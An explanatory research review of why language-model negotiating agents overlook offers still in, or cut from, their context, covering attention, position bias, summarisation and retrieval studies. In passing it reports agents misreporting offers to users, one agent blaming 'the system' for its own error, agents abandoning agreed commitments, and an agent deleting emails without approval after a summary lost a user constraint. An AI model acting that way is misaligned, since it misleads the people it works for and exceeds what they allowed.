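# Missed offers in long negotiations between language models, and what supplying the true record can and cannot fix

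## What does it mean for a model to miss an offer it has been shown?

A language-model negotiator is a program that bargains in ordinary written language on behalf of a person or a company. It runs on a large language model, a system that continues a given text. The person sets the goal and the limits (what to buy, how much to spend), and the program exchanges messages with a seller, or with the seller's own program, until the two sides agree or give up. Researchers mostly study these negotiators in small games with known payoffs. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran a tournament in which five leading models haggled over single items in 15,000 negotiations. Each side had a reservation price, the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will take, and neither knew the other's.

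In a long negotiation, a language model sometimes writes or acts as if the other side had never made an offer that is in the transcript, the full sequence of messages exchanged. This is a missed offer. The usual remedy is to give the model a correct list of the offers, and how much that helps depends on what went wrong.

A language model retains nothing between replies, as *Synthius-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory for chat assistants, points out. The surrounding software therefore commonly resends the whole conversation each time it needs a new message. The model reads this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account when it writes its next message. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) compares this window to working memory.

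According to *Synthius-Mem*, leading models have context windows of between 200,000 and 1 million tokens. Experimental negotiations use little of that. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents divide a pool of resources over four rounds, with up to five messages a side in each round. Two of their three models took in an average of about 6,000 tokens per agent per round, or 3% of a 200,000-token window. A model that overlooks an offer in a game this size probably still had the text in its window, which makes the error an in-context miss. In a truncation loss, software cuts the offer or summarises it away before the model writes. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) reports that negotiations quickly diverged when the message history was shortened.

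### When an offer is open

An open offer is one that the other side can still accept under the rules of the negotiation, and those rules vary. In ordinary contract law, a counter-offer usually ends the offer it answers. A buyer who replies to a price of $10,400 with a bid of $9,800 normally cannot later accept the $10,400 unless the seller renews it. The parties can agree otherwise, for instance when the seller states that the offer will stay open despite any counter-offers.

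In many bargaining games, an agent can't go back and accept an earlier offer. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied agents that negotiate for a user in seven such games. At each turn, an agent can propose terms, accept the other side's latest proposal or, if its user is available, ask the user for guidance. Each new proposal from the other side replaces its previous one, so an agent that overlooks a proposal from ten turns back is not missing a deal it could still sign.

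A model that overlooks a lapsed offer may still have lost something, because the offer shows what the other side was willing to concede. A seller who once offered $10,400 with delivery has revealed, if it bargains sensibly, that its reservation price was no higher than that at the time. A buyer's agent that uses this can press for the same terms again, while one that overlooks it bargains as if the seller were tougher than the transcript shows. Subtracting one price from another doesn't measure the loss, because the seller might have refused to return to the old terms.

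All this assumes that an offer was made. Bergemann and colleagues note that a price in free text can be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market, so they have their agents make offers through separate software commands. When models negotiate in plain messages, some apparent missed offers will be disagreements over whether a sentence was an offer.

### An invented sale

Suppose a company wants a machine and authorises its agent to spend up to $11,500, delivery included. At turn 9 the seller offers the machine at $10,400 with delivery included, and says the offer stays open until the talks end. The seller never withdraws it. At turn 31 the buyer's agent writes that delivery was never included, and then agrees to pay $10,900 plus $300 for delivery.

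The company pays $11,200 when it could have paid $10,400, so missing the offer costs it $800. Bergemann and colleagues define a buyer's gain as its reservation price minus the price it pays. By that measure, the company gains $300 instead of the $1,100 it would have gained by accepting the open offer, a loss of nearly three-quarters.

A count of deals closed does not show any of this, because the deal went through and so raises the agent's deal rate. The price was also under $11,500, so the deal meets the requirement of individual rationality, which is that an agent never accept a price worse than its own limit. A measure of each side's share of the total gain would show a poor result, but it would not distinguish a missed offer from conceding too fast.

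Published results support this, with some complications. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents bargain faithfully for their users. Models that reach a deal in a larger share of episodes also tend to have a larger share of faithful successes (rank correlation 0.90), so deal rates are useful for ranking models. But the paper also warns that reaching a deal does not prove that the agent represented its user faithfully in that particular negotiation, and the company that overpaid is concerned with its own negotiation.

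Pan and colleagues found essentially no link between an agent's payout and its misbehaviour, a category that includes false statements about the negotiation. The largest correlation, for false or incomplete reports to the user, was 0.03. Missed offers could still do harm that this result doesn't show, because the category mixes many kinds of error and some false statements will happen to help the agent that makes them. The software also showed the user the exact terms before a deal became final, so the user could reject a deal based on a false report. With a correlation this close to zero, nobody can identify the agents with this problem from their payouts.

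At turn 31, the agent makes a false statement and pays too much, but either error could have happened without the other. If the seller had corrected the statement by pointing back to turn 9, and the agent had then accepted the $10,400, the false statement would have cost nothing. The agent could also have paid the $11,200 without comment, losing the same $800 but leaving no false statement in the transcript to find.

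### Five errors that resemble a missed offer

Several other failures leave similar traces in a transcript. The table shows how each might look in a variant of the invented sale.

| Error | How it might look in the sale |
|---|---|
| Missed offer | The agent writes that delivery was never included, and bargains accordingly |
| Inventing an offer | The agent tells the company that the seller has offered $9,900, a price that appears nowhere in the transcript |
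| Treating a dead offer as open | The seller withdraws the $10,400 offer at turn 20, and the agent tries to accept it at turn 31 |
| Confusing who offered what | The agent credits the seller with a price that the agent itself proposed |
| Forgetting its own promise | The agent promises to pay within ten days, and later sends an order with sixty-day terms |
| Knowing of an offer but failing to use it | The agent's private reasoning mentions the $10,400 offer, and the agent pays $11,200 anyway |

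Inventing an offer is the reverse of missing one. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* measured something close to this, which is how often agents asked for approval of an amount that the other side had not offered. This happened in 27% of episodes for gpt-oss-20b and in 0 to 7% for the other models. These rates are little help in estimating how often models miss offers, since an agent could easily be prone to one error and not the other.

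In the games of Pan and colleagues, an agent can't accept an offer that is no longer open, because the software ties acceptance to the latest proposal. But an agent that bargains by email can write "we accept your $10,400" long after the seller has withdrawn that price, leaving the two companies to dispute whether they have a contract.

A transcript from the same study shows an agent confusing who offered what. Two agents were dividing two hats, three books and a ball, and one had agreed with its user to open by demanding both hats and the ball. The other agent moved first, and proposed that the user take the hats while its own side took the books and the ball. The user's agent told the user that the other side had offered both hats and the ball. In its private reasoning, which the experimenters logged, it wrote that the other agent "has proposed exactly what I was planning to open with".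 The user approved a deal worth 7 points to it, when the real proposal was worth 6. In its later reasoning, the agent acknowledged the mistake, but it told the user in its next message that the system was responsible for the discrepancy. The user rejected the real terms.

This case also shows that the rows of the table can overlap. The agent credited its own plan to the other side and so lost track of the offer the other side had made. Pan and colleagues instead sort such errors by audience. "Misreporting" is a report to the user that contradicts the negotiation or leaves out an important alternative, and "misunderstanding" is an inaccurate statement to the other side about the state of the talks. The sentence at turn 31 would count as a misunderstanding. One of their own examples would too. In it, an agent claimed that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000, when the increase was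 only $200, from $10,800 to $11,000. That agent got the size of the concession wrong but had not missed the offer, so a rate for either label covers much more than missed offers.

Yao and colleagues use the term "proposer amnesia" for agents losing track of their own promises. In their game, both agents earn nothing if their combined purchases exceed the supply. In one round, an agent proposed to take 2 units of stone and 8 of wood and leave its partner 8 of stone and 2 of wood. The partner accepted. When buying, the proposer worked out its best purchase from scratch and ordered 10 units of wood, the entire supply. The partner bought its 2 units of wood as agreed, so both scored zero.

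The paper says that the proposer's reasoning at that point contains no reference to the agreement. This is slightly too strong, because the printed reasoning assumes that the partner took "around 5-8 stone as discussed". The reasoning therefore still drew on part of the conversation but left out the proposer's own limit on wood.

Yao and colleagues contrast this with an agent that proposed to take 6 units of stone, got its partner's consent, and then announced in its last message that it would take all 10. They call this "self-commitment abandonment", and it looks more like breaking a promise than forgetting one. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, and they list separating such breakdowns from rational defection as future work.

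An agent can also have the relevant fact available and still bargain badly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some agents a list of the other side's preferences. These agents formed largely accurate beliefs about what their partner valued, often well before the end, but the beliefs did little to shape how they bargained. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Sonnet model from Anthropic tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it knew its own value or cost. These findings are only related to the case in the table, because neither concerns knowledge of a particular offer. If an agent pays $11,200 for a similar reason, reminding it of the $10,400 offer may change nothing, because it already had that information.

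### Is a missed offer a hallucination?

People often call any false output of a language model a hallucination, and some would call the statement at turn 31 a "context-window hallucination". A search of research preprints found no published definition of that phrase, though one may exist elsewhere. Here it loosely means a statement about the conversation that the conversation contradicts.

Researchers also disagree about the broader term, hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a model given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who judges answers by real-world facts would find nothing wrong with it. The paper proposes to unite the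 competing definitions by treating hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output. It distinguishes this from errors that can occur even when the model of the world is correct.

If the "world" is the negotiation, the sentence about delivery fits this definition well. The silent overpayment is harder to classify. An agent might pay $11,200 because its picture of the talks lacks the turn-9 offer, or because it bargains poorly despite having an accurate picture. Whether the word applies would depend on the cause, which an observer usually cannot see because the payment is the same either way.

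Other papers do count omissions as hallucinations. *Medication counseling with large language models* includes "simply disregarding relevant facts" among the ways a model can hallucinate, so the silent payment may qualify. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into 11 detailed categories, has a narrower rule for omissions. Its "Information Omission" category covers output that leaves out details of the input, but only when the task calls for a complete and accurate account of it. Under this rule, an agent hallucinates if it has to list every open offer for the company and leaves out the one from turn 9, but not if it sends the seller a message agreeing to $10,900 plus $300, since nobody expects such a message to list earlier offers. The turn-31 sentence belongs in a different category, for output that contradicts the input, often through a failure to recall it. A count of hallucinations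 based on *HAD* would therefore include that false sentence but not the payment that cost the company $800.

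## Why can a model overlook an offer that is still in its context?

In an in-context miss, the model receives the offer with the rest of the transcript, but this doesn't guarantee that the offer affects its next message. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model fails to use a passage in its context. The passage may be poorly placed, similar passages may interfere with it, the model may connect the passage's parts wrongly, or an earlier misreading may carry forward. The experiments described below all used question answering, look-up tasks or help with a user's request. None involved bargaining, so their error rates are not rates of missed offers.

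### How attention works

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise these vectors in a stack of layers. Attention is the step that carries information from one token to another. Each layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. When the model is about to produce its next word, a single head works as follows:

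1. It computes a "query" from the vector of the latest token, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of every token so far.
2. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. After scaling by a constant, this gives each token a score, which is higher when query and key match well.
3. It converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
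4. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds them together, and passes the result on to update the vector of the latest token.

Suppose one token carries the offer that matters, and n other tokens carry similar offers that don't. The right one scores 3 and the others score 0. The right offer gets an attention weight of e³/(e³ + n), where e³ is about 20. With 10 distractors the weight is 0.67, and with 100 it is 0.17. This drop is called dilution, and it happens even though the query matches the right offer as well as before.

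Text similar to the right offer dilutes its attention weight far more than unrelated text does. If 10,000 tokens of small talk each scored 10 points below the distractors, together they would take less weight than one distractor. A higher score for the right offer can also make up for a larger number of distractors. To keep half the weight against n distractors, the right offer must score higher than them by the natural logarithm of n, which is 2.3 for 10 distractors and 4.6 for 100. Training could produce differences of that size.

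The calculation covers only one attention head, and other heads may score the same tokens quite differently. Even at 0.17, the right offer has 20 times the weight of any single distractor, and later layers can amplify that difference. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also copy the offer into its notes, so that it appears again near the end of the text. The calculation shows how old offers could interfere with a current one, but not how often a model will make a mistake.

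*Learning to Forget* (2026) makes the stronger claim that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively inhibiting old entries. Every stored token does take part in every attention calculation, but a low enough score pushes a token's weight close to zero, so a network can learn to ignore a withdrawn offer. Whether a given model has learned this has to be tested.

### Position in the text

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Models did best when it came at the beginning or the end, and worse when it came in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20% depending on the position. The model scored 88.3% when it saw only the right passage and 56.1% when it saw no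 passages, and at its worst it did less well than with no passages.

In a simpler task, Liu and colleagues asked models to look up one entry in a list of up to 300 random codes. Several models were again less accurate when the entry was in the middle. Putting the question before the list as well as after it brought accuracy close to perfect, though it made little difference with the passages. A model in a negotiation rarely has the question in advance. A standard transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it processes turn 9 without information about which detail will matter at turn 31.

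Researchers disagree about why models miss information in the middle of a long input. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that a deep transformer favours the beginning and end of its input before any training. It calls this effect a "structural inevitability" but leaves open whether suitable training could remove it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the problem to the training data. It reports that the problem was largely overcome by retraining a small model on questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens, anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Both could be right if the bias exists before training and training can reduce it.

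The middle of a text isn't always the worst place for a fact. *HELMET* (2024), a general test of models on long texts, placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models tended to favour the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. A short review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) concludes that the effect of position varies with the model, the length of the text and the task.

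The effect now looks much smaller on the original kind of task. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the right document at five positions among 20. In English and without extended reasoning, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model, 2.1 for GPT-5.2, and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Each position was tested with 500 questions, so some of a two-point gap may be chance. The gap for DeepSeek-V4 rose to 6.2 points in Arabic, so a negotiation in another language could carry more risk. Li and colleagues used different questions from the 2023 experiment, so comparing the two sets of figures shows the direction of change better than its size.

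*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. Models had to solve a school maths problem placed in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other material. A Qwen model solved 4% of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. The models could solve such problems when a copy was placed at the end. Putting the problem in the middle twice raised MiMo-v2-Flash to 70% and Kimi k2.5 to 92%, but left Qwen at 4%.

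The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues ended the input with a question that pointed to the document the model needed. In the maths test, the task itself was in the middle of the input. An old offer falls between these cases. If the seller asks about it directly, the model has a question to guide it, but if the seller only proposes a new price, the model has to connect that price with the old offer unprompted. The maths test is also about as long as the negotiations in Yao and colleagues' game.

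### Competition from superseded offers

In haggling, the same few terms keep changing. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on this kind of repeated change, using a task adapted from research on human memory. A model read a stream of updates to the values of 46 categories, such as "tools" and "landform", and then had to give the latest value for each. The updates came in mixed order, with between 3 and 400 per category. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 to 40 lowered it about as much as going from 40 to 400. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. Telling the models to disregard old values helped only slightly.

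More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream of updates fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46, so length alone can't explain the errors. But the number of outdated values in the text also stayed the same, which makes this version weaker evidence about their effect than the main experiment.

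Models scored lower when values were longer. With 20 updates per category, every model scored below 40% when each value was ten words run together. An offer that combines a price, a delivery date and payment terms is more like one of these long values than like a single word, although its parts make sense together, unlike a string of unrelated words.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the experiment with 39 models and asked for either the latest value or the first one. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value held up much better, at 96% with 50 values and 25% with 300.

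The question about the first value is closer to the problem of missed offers than the question about the latest value, because it asks about an old statement that later ones have not erased. About half of the wrong answers to it (50.8%) gave no value. When models got the latest value wrong, the most common error (56.1%) was to give an earlier value from the same category. In a negotiation, the similar mistake would be to treat an offer that is no longer open as if it still were.

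Few negotiations over a single machine run to 50 versions of the price. The average model could still recall the first value after 50 versions, so competition between offers seems unlikely to make a model miss an opening offer in an ordinary sale. Models could be more likely to miss offers from the middle of a negotiation, but neither paper tested this. Wang and Sun asked only for the last value, and Chattaraj and Raj asked only for the first and the last.

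The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all levels in a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 for recalling the latest value, while o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 22. The Claude result weakens Wang and Sun's suggestion that the limit is inherent in transformers. The models named in these two papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the problem has shrunk in 2026.

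### Connecting price, item and speaker

To use an offer, a model must connect who made it, what it was for, and the price. Researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined binding inside nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models were given texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", then asked what Tim loves.

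A network could reach the answer by three routes. In the positional route, it identifies that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item from that clause. In the lexical route, it uses the word "Tim" to retrieve the item that appears with it. In the reflexive route, it follows a pointer directly to "tea".

To tell these routes apart, the researchers ran the model on another text, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. They copied part of the model's internal state from that run into the original run, just before the model retrieved its answer. If the model relied on position, it would now answer "jam", the second item in the original text. The lexical route would give "ale", which Ann loves in the original text, and the reflexive route would give "pie".

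With 20 clauses, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and in many of the remaining errors the model picked a nearby clause. The other two routes partly made up for this. A formula combining all three reproduced the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every clause as equally likely.

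The researchers deliberately gave the network conflicting signals, so these percentages don't show how often a model mixes up clauses in ordinary use. When the researchers inserted 10,000 tokens of filler into one small model's input, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models do badly with the middle of long texts.

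Bargaining may also be harder than these lists because the same words recur. Every name and item in the experiment was distinct, so the word "Tim" identified one clause. In a negotiation, "delivery" may appear in a dozen offers from both sides. The lexical route would then have many candidates, and the network might have to rely more on position, which is unreliable in the middle. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and the experiment did not test it.

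A model could miss an offer through a binding failure if it attached the seller's price to the wrong speaker or combined it with the delivery terms of the offer next to it. In Pan and colleagues' study, the agent that credited its own opening plan to the other side made this general kind of error. Nobody examined that agent's internal states, so the cause is unknown. The nine models in the binding study belong to the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which were released in 2024, so the study doesn't show how well the models of 2026 keep such details together.

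### Holding on to an early misreading

A transcript also contains the model's own messages, which may be wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split complete instructions for coding, maths and four other tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

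In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models performed on average 39% worse when instructions were split across messages than when they received the full instruction at once. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since the models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to premature answers. In the coding and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The researchers suggest that an early answer contains guesses about missing details, and that the model later relies on those guesses even after the user has contradicted them.

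This comparison doesn't prove that answering early caused the worse results. The researchers didn't control when a model answered, and some problems may lead to both early answers and wrong ones. The pattern also has exceptions. For a few models, including DeepSeek-R1, waiting until the last fifth gave worse results than answering slightly earlier.

Another of their experiments supports the explanation better. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message, and GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. But it scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces in one message with no conversation before it. The latest message contained the full instruction in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation must cause the remaining gap of 14 points. The model's own failed attempts are an obvious candidate.

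Laban and colleagues also found a position effect across turns. In one task, the user supplied new documents at each turn, and the model updated a summary with citations. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for turn 2 or turn 3. The effect was typically weaker in the better models.

A negotiating agent could be misled by its own mistaken statement. If it writes early on that delivery costs extra, and the seller then includes delivery in the price, the agent's statement remains in the transcript and may shape later messages. However, the simulated user in Laban's conversations was cooperative and only added details to a fixed task. In a negotiation, terms change, and the other side may have reasons to leave a misunderstanding uncorrected.

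The explanation for this drop is disputed. In the newest evidence, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop comes from a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, not from a lack of capability. They report a method that substantially reduces the drop in a range of models. If they are right, a model should be less likely to overlook a clearly worded offer than a vague hint about price. Their result suggests that system builders can reduce the drop, but it doesn't show that newer models are less prone to it without such help.

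### Claims that an offer was never made

To correctly answer "you never offered that," a model has to rule out every passage in the transcript, whereas it can confirm an offer by finding just one.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill by asking 14 models to list what had been removed from a text. Each model was given the original, which was a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes, and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers missing. The F1 score penalises a model both for failing to list missing items and for listing items that were not missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on texts that came to only about 5,000 tokens in total.

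The task was much easier when the researchers added lines instead of removing them. Three of the models found nearly all the lines inserted into poems, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. Putting a placeholder wherever something was missing improved performance by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention has trouble with gaps because a gap has no token, and therefore no key for a query to match.

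The connection with missed offers is indirect. The models in *AbsenceBench* were given both versions and failed to notice that something had been removed, whereas an agent that wrongly denies an offer has one transcript and misses something still in it. Both tasks require a model to judge when nothing in a text matches. A single attention head is poorly suited to this because its weights always add up to 1, so it returns a mixture of values even when every match is poor, and the rest of the network has to detect that. Fu and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their scores can't show how well a 2026 model would do.

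Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, report an error closer to a missed offer. They inserted invented facts into a long text made from Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. In some runs, they also told the models that if the answer was not in the text, they should say they didn't know. When the text filled its 272,000-token context, GPT-5 mini correctly reported 89% of the facts without this instruction and 72% with it. The instruction raised the model's score for avoiding made-up answers from 73% to 90%, but it also led the model to deny knowledge of facts that were in the text.

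The other three models lost at most two points on the same measure. GPT-5 mini's failures appeared mainly when the text filled more than 60% of its capacity, and text of that length is far longer than the negotiations in published experiments. Still, a company that tells its agent never to refer to an offer unless it is certain could end up with fewer invented offers but more missed ones, especially if the agent has to read a large file of correspondence.

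Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text in different patterns. Under the cautious instruction, GPT-5 mini reported none of them when they were concentrated around the middle of the text. This matters because a seller may state a price in one message and the delivery terms in another. The experiment was small, with one set of questions for each combination of pattern and instruction. Their statistical test treats the ten answers as independent, although they came from the same text, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

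### Which cause would fit a negotiation?

These explanations all come from other tasks, and each would have different effects in a negotiation. If position is the cause, moving the same offer to another turn should change how often agents miss it. If superseded offers compete with the current one, agents should miss it more often when the seller has revised the price more times, even in transcripts of equal length. Binding failures should lead agents to mix up details, such as attributing the right price to the wrong speaker. If an early misreading is the cause, the agent should make a false statement before the miss, and deleting that statement should make the miss less likely.

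Such tests could examine errors already reported in negotiation studies. In the "proposer amnesia" case that Yao and colleagues describe, the agent made a promise and a conflicting purchase in the same round, so a long transcript full of old offers probably doesn't explain the error. But a single transcript can't show whether the network failed to retrieve the promise or retrieved it and gave it no weight.

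## What happens when earlier turns are cut or summarised?

A model can't use an offer that its software has removed from the prompt. In a long conversation, the software may drop the oldest messages, keep only a fixed number of recent ones, replace old messages with a summary, or store everything and retrieve the passages that look relevant. Any of these can cause a truncation loss. In the invented sale, the seller's turn-9 offer was $10,400 with delivery included, open until the talks end. The software can lose the whole offer, or keep the price and lose the words about delivery.

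### How fast a negotiation fills the window

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models to bargain. An agent started with about 2,500 tokens of instructions, and each round added an average of about 1,100 more, made up of a 500-token prompt update, 300 tokens of the agent's own output and 300 tokens of results from the software. At that rate, a 16,000-token window is full after 12 or 13 rounds. The researchers set their cut-off at 13,312 tokens, which a negotiation growing at the same rate would pass in its tenth round.

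About 3.2% of negotiations overflowed early in training, and the share fell as the models learned to finish sooner. When a negotiation overflowed, the software ended it without a deal instead of cutting old messages, so these runs can't show how an agent behaves when it can no longer see an earlier offer.

Current context windows are far larger. At the same growth per round, a negotiation would take about 180 rounds to fill a 200,000-token window and about 900 to fill a million-token window. By turn 31, the invented sale would have used at most 36,600 tokens, less than a fifth of the smaller window.

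A negotiation over one machine therefore seldom forces the software to cut anything. But an agent may also have to read contracts, catalogues and old emails, which take up the same window. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent software also commonly summarises well before the window is full, to avoid "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its input grows.

### Dropping old messages

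Suppose the software keeps the agent's instructions and the last ten messages. The turn-9 offer is still in the prompt when the agent writes turn 19, but it is gone at turn 20. At turn 31, the prompt contains the agent's $11,500 spending limit and a demand for $10,900 plus $300, which is within that limit. Nothing in the prompt shows that a better offer is open. If the seller had mentioned "the $10,400 I quoted" at turn 25, the prompt would include the earlier price but not the delivery terms.

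Other software drops the oldest messages only when the window is full. The offer then usually stays in the window longer, but when it disappears depends on how much else the agent reads. A long contract pasted in at turn 15 could push turn 9 out.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) reports an early test of such cuts. It compared three settings, in which agents saw none of the earlier dialogue, only the latest message, or all of it. With a shortened history, negotiations quickly diverged because the agents could not recover from the gaps in the transcript. The paper gives no figures for this, and its main experiments used the full history.

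In the paper's formulas, the limit applies to the agent's own messages. The agent may have kept the other side's offers and lost only its own replies, which would be a different problem from losing an offer. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that generation, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Summaries that lose a condition

In compaction, the software pauses the agent, has a language model summarise the conversation, and replaces the original text with the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists several products that do this, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the widely used toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary no longer reaches the model in later steps.

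*RECAP* (2026) prints the instructions given to its summariser, which are to write a concise summary of progress and key decisions, important constraints, next steps and any critical data. An offer that nobody has accepted is neither a decision nor a next step, so the summariser has to classify it as critical data or not.

If compaction happens at turn 20 of the sale, a plausible summary is "Seller has come down to $10,400; buyer wants a lower price." At turn 31, the agent can still tell that $10,900 is more than $10,400, but the summary omits that the lower price covered delivery and that the seller promised to keep it open, so the agent may treat the offer as lapsed. A second summary won't restore these details. In *RECAP*, only the original task, the newest summary and the latest step carry forward.

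The summariser also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. Delivery, for example, may look minor at turn 20 but become worth $300 when the seller starts charging for it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes this problem and adds that the agent can't detect errors from the shortened text alone.

A longer negotiation probably makes this worse. In tests of four models, *Parallel Context Compaction* found that summaries stayed about the same length regardless of the instructions or how long the input was. A summariser like this has fewer words for each offer as the number of offers grows.

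The closest measurements are of lost instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied "side constraints", which are users' instructions about how an agent should carry out a task. In one example, a summary dropped such a constraint and recast the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails without approval. Summaries kept at most 28.6% of a set of constraints that users had given in real coding sessions.

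*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules through repeated summaries. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. About a third of the rules therefore survived ten summaries, compared with the 2% or so that would have survived if every summary had lost a third of the remaining rules. This suggests that rules that get through the first summary are much more likely to get through later ones. No other method of compaction consistently beat the default summary, even when the software saved the full text to a file.

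The rates for offers could be higher or lower than these. A summariser may keep delivery terms because it treats them as part of the price, or it may drop them more readily than it would drop a rule because no user told the agent to obey them.

### Retrieving selected passages

Software can also store the whole transcript and place only selected passages in the prompt. It typically turns each message into a vector and picks those closest to a query. At turn 31, the query might be the seller's demand for $10,900 plus delivery. Other messages about price or delivery may match that query more closely than the turn-9 message does, so if the software retrieves only four, it may miss turn 9. Retrieval can also cause the opposite error, because if the software finds an offer but not the seller's later withdrawal of it, the agent will treat the offer as open.

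Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested a system that retrieved four messages from a conversation about a shopping bill. The model needed the original prices to correct a wrong total. It succeeded in 6% of cases when the software searched for messages related to the correction, and in 9% when it searched for the prices themselves. The prices appeared only once, and many later messages repeated the wrong total. An offer that a seller makes once, before twenty turns of haggling, could be similarly hard to retrieve.

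### Is a faulty summary worse than none?

Kwon's paper is subtitled "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One". In its main experiment, the model received a list of purchases, such as 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and a false statement that the pens came to $27. After the model had adopted a total of $55 instead of the correct $46, Kwon began a new session containing only a short note about the first one. The user then told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong and asked it to check again.

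When the note held only the wrong total, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 never found the right answer. When the note kept the purchases and dropped the total, they found it in 99% and 100% of cases, respectively. Padding the bad note with neutral text made no difference, so the note's content mattered, not its length.

When Llama and Grok couldn't recover the answer, both always declined to give a total if the note was empty. If the note contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Kwon repeated this with six more models. A faulty note was never better than an empty one, but it was worse for only four of the eight models. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined either way.

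Those four models could decline because they were answering in free text. When Kwon required them to fill in a number, they repeated the old wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. With an empty note they never gave that total, although the numbers they gave were also wrong.

Kwon's test on booking dialogues is closer to a negotiation. A customer stated a time, and a later confirmation gave a different one. When the note contained only the false confirmation, Claude Opus entered a wrong time in 49% of cases, though it marked the time as unverified. It never entered a wrong time when the note was empty. Llama entered a wrong time in 59% of cases with the false confirmation and 27% with an empty note, while Claude Sonnet never did in either condition.

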